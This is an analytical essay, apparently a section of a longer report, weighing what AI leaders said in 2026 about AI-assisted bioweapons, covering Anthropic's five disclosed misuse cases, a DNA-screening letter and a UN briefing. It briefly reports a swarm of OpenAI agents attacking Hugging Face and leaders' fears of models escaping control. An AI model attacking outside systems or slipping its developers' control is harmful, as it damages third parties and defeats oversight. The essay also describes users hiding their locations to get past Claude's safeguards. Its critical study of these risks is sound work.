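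Amodei called this "very flimsy protection to rely on". He argues that motives can change, as can the kind of murder that is in fashion, and that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown patience. Advances in biology might also make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would create a new motive. And a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". These points are plausible, but he gives no data on how many people would try. He also thinks attacks probably won't happen the instant they become widely possible.

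Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives some evidence on who does try. It describes abuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026), it includes five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one of these cases, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help writing a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain.

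The people involved were scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody was announcing "in a comic book kind of way" a wish to kill everybody. The scientists look more like the skilled minority in Amodei's argument than his disturbed loner. But Anthropic picked out its most notable cases, and five such cases can't show how common either type is.

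### Why he expected defence to lag

Amodei wanted companies to block dangerous requests, governments to require more openness and eventually pass narrower laws, and researchers to develop better detection, air purification, vaccines and protective equipment. The classifiers that screen Claude's answers make up nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He worried that competitors would drop theirs to save money, since no law required classifiers.

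Amodei had limited hope for medical and technical defences, because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless the response is extremely fast, he wrote, "much of the damage will be done before a response is possible". He considered cyberattacks much less likely to kill people and thought defenders had at least some hope of keeping up with them. This asymmetry explains why an engineered epidemic could kill millions before anyone stopped it. Extinction would also require that no response, isolation or natural resistance ever saved anybody, and he did not argue that this would happen.

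### From testing laws to a slower pace

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei looked back at 2023 and 2024 and wrote that AI might one day produce "biological weapons that could threaten millions", or misbehave autonomously in ways that in extreme cases "could even threaten humanity itself". This matches the distinction he drew for the Senate three years earlier between the two scales of harm.

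A later passage is less clear about whether he meant mass death or extinction. Amodei compared the AI of the time to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He thought the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear materials, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and might call for tougher rules. His example, in a footnote, was "truly severe biological risks", which he said could be harder to manage than cyber risks and cause a much greater catastrophe. He did not say how severe, and a threat to humanity need not be a threat of extinction.

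His proposed law would treat AI developers somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft makers. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents. That same month, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that also proposed public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

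In January Amodei wanted to begin with transparency rules, but in a later essay he asked for binding law. He attributed the change mainly to what Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had revealed about cyber risks. He was still forecasting the biological danger, writing that biological risks "may soon follow".

By September Amodei wanted to slow AI development, an idea he had called "fundamentally untenable" in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he listed bioterrorism among the risks of AI, along with cyberattacks, loss of control and economic disruption, but he gave two other reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.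 Kaelber wrote that the five biological cases had intensified the debate over slowing AI, but Amodei's argument for a slowdown does not depend on them.

In November he returned to the condition he had dropped from his spoken testimony in 2023. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He thought people could make the risks of AI "very small" if they made the right choices.

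### The charge of self-interest

Sceptics had said in 2023 that warnings about AI's power help to sell it. Anthropic had a much larger commercial interest by 2026. The Decoder noted that the company filed a draft for a public share offering in early June, the month of Amodei's essay on policy. Ortutay reported that Anthropic was still planning the offering when it published the biological cases in September.

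In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) made the charge most bluntly, calling "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who responded to the September disclosures by complaining that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified". Karpf (2026), a more careful critic, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei believes what he says, but argued that the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would make its rivals do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

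Amodei acknowledged that his warnings had drawn accusations of hype and of trying to capture the regulators. In June he rejected the idea that AI has a public relations problem, and wrote that people worry "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quoted another reply to such accusations, from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of acting irresponsibly. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He had little reason to flatter the company, so he is a useful witness to its staff's sincerity, but he was writing about AI itself, not biological weapons.

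Some of Amodei's positions also fit badly with the charge. The state transparency laws he supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do little to keep start-ups out, although this doesn't answer Karpf's point about larger rivals. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted passages of the November essay in which Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with AI legislation. Someone who only wanted to protect a business would probably not ask for either. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both legal points. Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue for its mission, which Mowshowitz thought was sometimes true and sometimes not.

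Anthropic can profit from a warning even when it is correct, so the company's motives matter most where outsiders have to trust it. Researchers outside the company tested the DNA orders, so its motives matter little there. They matter a good deal for the claim that models had perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success, because Amodei cited Anthropic's own measurements without saying which ones he meant.

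## What Altman, Hassabis and other leaders said in 2026, alone and together

Much of Amodei's plan depends on AI companies refusing to help a would-be attacker. In April 2026 Altman thought "pretty responsible companies" could limit misuse through training and classifiers, but only while they alone controlled the most capable models. In the transcript of Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, he adds that "we're not that far away" from highly capable open-source models that are very good at biology. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, a problem Amodei had raised with the Senate in 2023.

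Altman thought society should prepare for terrorists who try to make "novel pathogens" with such models. "That's no longer a theoretical thing," he said, "or it's not going to be for much longer." The second half of that remark leaves open whether the danger had already arrived. He cited no test or incident and did not say how many people such a pathogen might kill.

The word "novel" matters because an argument that biological weapons could cause extinction would probably have to involve a new pathogen, rather than the known diseases that worried Heidecke in 2025. But a new pathogen can be milder than a known one, and Altman did not suggest that a new one might kill everybody.

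Axios's (2026) written column on the interview quoted the line about terrorists but left out his reference to open-source models, which makes Altman seem to be talking about products like his own. The columnists added, in their own words rather than Altman's, that "some random idiot, or some rogue nation" could use the companies' models to start the next pandemic. They also noted that he had every reason to hype the technology to raise money. A warning about open-source models is also convenient for a company that competes with them, although in this interview Altman used it to argue for better public defences and did not ask for restrictions on open models.

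### Two biodefence programmes

In June, OpenAI published a five-part plan for those defences, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The company would give vetted institutions access to its stronger biological models, such as GPT-Rosalind, which it had introduced in April for biology and drug research. It would also help them develop vaccines and treatments faster, and support systems that detect outbreaks early. The other two parts are work on diagnosis and emergency response, including better masks and cleaner air, and measuring whether any of this helps. OpenAI expects biological abilities to spread to other developers' models, and it wants defenders to have good tools "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm".

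The plan does not estimate the size of the threat or mention extinction. OpenAI writes that "biological crises" could affect families, health systems, food supplies and economies, but gives no death toll. It counts natural outbreaks and accidental releases as biological threats, along with deliberate misuse, and attributes many of the challenges to causes unrelated to AI. This broad definition makes sense for defence, since a vaccine works the same way whatever the disease's origin, but it leaves unclear how much of the danger OpenAI thinks comes from AI.

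Google DeepMind announced a similar "bioresilience" programme in July with Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company. It aims to improve pathogen tracking, vaccine design and outbreak response. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reported that the company had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year and was giving additional trusted researchers and governments access to its models. Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, told Axios that "everyone agrees we can't get this wrong", but neither she nor the company put a number on the harm.

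Hassabis had spoken to Axios earlier that week about regulating AI in general. He wanted a standards body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. As in earlier years, his colleagues said more about biology than he did. His clearest commitment on the subject was a letter he had signed with his rivals the month before.

### The open letter of 4 June

The letter called on Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. One of its organisers, the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, published the text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

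Biologists routinely order DNA online from suppliers that make the requested sequence and ship it. Under the proposal, suppliers would first have to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate. Companies that make DNA synthesis machines would have similar duties. Suppliers would also have to record what they sold and to whom, so that investigators could trace a dangerous sequence that had slipped through. The signatories thought that knowing orders could be traced would also deter people from misuse. Many large suppliers already take such precautions voluntarily, and an industry consortium has promoted them since 2009. But in the test Amodei cited in January, nearly every supplier filled a dangerous order, which suggests that voluntary screening has large gaps.

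None of these duties would fall on AI developers. The heads of the AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry, which required little of them. But executives of DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too, and a supplier that already pays for screening may well want its competitors to have to do the same. Unlike safeguards on models, screening works whichever model an attacker has used, including the open-source ones that worried Altman.

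The signatories wrote that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists" on questions about technical laboratory procedures, even in the virologists' own fields. They cited no study, but the description fits the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on it, twice the average of virologists answering questions in their own specialities, and newer models are much more capable than o3. The test consists of written questions, so it does not measure whether anyone can carry out the procedures.

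The letter's signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but added that "the trend is hard to dispute". They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barrier that has kept bad actors from biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Amodei had gone further in January, when he suggested that models might already contain all the knowledge an attacker needs.

The letter's caution probably helped to attract a wide range of signatories. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, signed alongside people whose claims he often criticises. So did David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They could all agree because, as they wrote, support for screening "does not depend on any particular view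 of AI". A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone expects an AI-assisted attack, and no evidence that they fear extinction, which the letter never mentions.

Press coverage of the letter introduced the subject of human survival. After summarizing the letter, Semafor noted that some scholars rank engineered pandemics and AI among the greatest threats to human survival. Fortune's headline said the chief executives were warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", but they had written only of a real possibility that knowledge barriers would erode.

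Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to require screening, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in February. It would make sellers screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless products, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. The letter praised the legislative efforts under way without naming the bill, but OpenAI endorsed it by name, according to NSCEB (2026), the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology. On 5 June the bill was still moving slowly through Congress. If it does not pass before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

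### Why the evidence is mixed

The letter does not list the evidence on either side. The best reason for doubt is still the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which found no significant gain for novices. Those models are now well over a year old, but the trial measured how well people could do hands-on laboratory work, which the virology test does not measure.

History also gives the doubters some support, since biological agents account for only 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited. Amodei would reply that such attacks are rare because few people have the skill, which AI might change. But the figure doesn't show whether that is the reason or whether few people want to carry out such attacks, in which case AI matters much less.

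The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that 70% believed AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many thought the risk had already risen. The survey also measured only opinion, and the experts' main worry was a pandemic, not extinction.

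Bettelheim and Owens also described a danger that chatbot safeguards do not address. A Stanford team reported in August that it had designed a synthetic virus with a different kind of generative AI. Earlier in the year, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities had warned that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. These tools are more relevant to Altman's fear of novel pathogens than a chatbot's answers to laboratory questions are. But designing a virus is only one step towards a weapon, and the Stanford result does not show how much the tools would help someone without a laboratory or training.

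### Anthropic's five cases

In September Anthropic published the five cases of possible biological misuse that fed into the debate over slowing AI. They are unusual evidence because they concern what people did with a model outside a test, but they are hard to interpret.

One case was the grant application for research on chikungunya. Anthropic was suspicious partly because the work would have taken place at a military research institute, though the scientists appeared to be civilians. In another, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The other two concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

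All of this work could have had a peaceful purpose. The orthopoxvirus application was explicitly about weakening a virus, and one of the toxin projects aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants. Anthropic wrote that it did "not assert that they intended harm", and The New York Times reported that the company withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. The researchers had hidden their locations, but someone in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude would have a reason to do that even for innocent work.

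Anthropic argued that sophisticated attackers disguise their work as ordinary research, and that the scientists doing it may not know its purpose. Its example was the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a good reason not to rely on stated intentions. But if a hidden weapons programme would also produce innocent-looking research, no one can distinguish the two from the content of a conversation, and an outsider can't tell how many of the five cases were dangerous.

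The amount of help also varied. Anthropic estimated that the influenza researcher received limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and study design, because its classifiers had restricted the work to its weakest models. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, suggests more success than the company described. Its classifier did not block the orthopoxvirus work, or most of the work on the two toxin projects, because it is designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned accounts after investigating them. It concluded that classifiers are not enough, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

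The company also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic thought the five cases showed that state-linked researchers persistently seek out American models for work that someone could misuse, but not that an attack aided by Claude was imminent.

The influenza case is the most relevant to how many people a biological weapon could kill. Anthropic wrote that these viruses kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between people. A version that did could be among the worst disasters in history. If it infected everyone on Earth and killed half of them, about four billion people would survive. Bettelheim and Owens opened their report on the disclosure with that week's warnings about AI "destroying humanity", and called AI-enabled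 weapons one of the worst-case scenarios. Nothing in the five cases supports that scenario.

### The Security Council, 23 September

Less than two weeks later, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also addressed the meeting, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

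Amodei named two main risks, which were misuse, such as bioterrorists building weapons, and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, he considered both serious enough for the Council to consider and suggested that governments begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A 1972 treaty already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would matter mainly if it added duties for governments or AI developers.

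He also told the Council that AI, if people managed it poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". In his 2023 testimony he had used almost the same phrase only for the long-term risks, but this time he applied it to AI in general. The phrase could therefore cover an engineered plague, but he did not say that a biological weapon could end humanity.

Altman's quoted remarks were mostly about control and power. *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (Open Magazine, 2026) quotes him warning of systems that might "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" and reports him saying that no person, company or country should be able to use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that he also called any level of catastrophic AI risk unacceptable. That position is not specifically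 about extinction, since OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is far below extinction.

Altman's emphasis seems to have shifted since April, when he named cybersecurity and biology as the main areas of danger that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face. In an interview at the start of September for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he talked about that attack and about models becoming superhuman in many of their abilities. But he added, "I don't want to go too doomer here," and said things had gone quite well so far.

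### Where the companies put their own models

The companies' assessments of their models in mid-2026 were more restrained than some of their leaders' warnings. In July King told Axios that Google DeepMind had not reached a critical capability level in biology, and that it would not launch a model that had reached one without suitable safeguards. Under the definition the company adopted in late 2025, her assurance covers likely harm as well as a model's knowledge. OpenAI wrote in its June plan that its evaluations showed advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows". This could apply equally to work on a cure or a weapon, and it does not place any model at OpenAI's Critical level.

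Anthropic's position had changed the most. In September it wrote that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, had been "well below" the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer say this about its newer models, and it had released Claude Fable 5 with stricter limits on biological questions as a precaution. In 2025 it had been unable to rule out that its models could significantly help people with a basic scientific education. Now it could not rule out meaningful help for experts either, who are better placed to turn a model's advice into a working pathogen.

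In these statements, no leader declared that a model had reached a company's highest biological threshold. The leaders also made them before the companies released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models in the autumn, so the statements cannot show whether those models have reached it.
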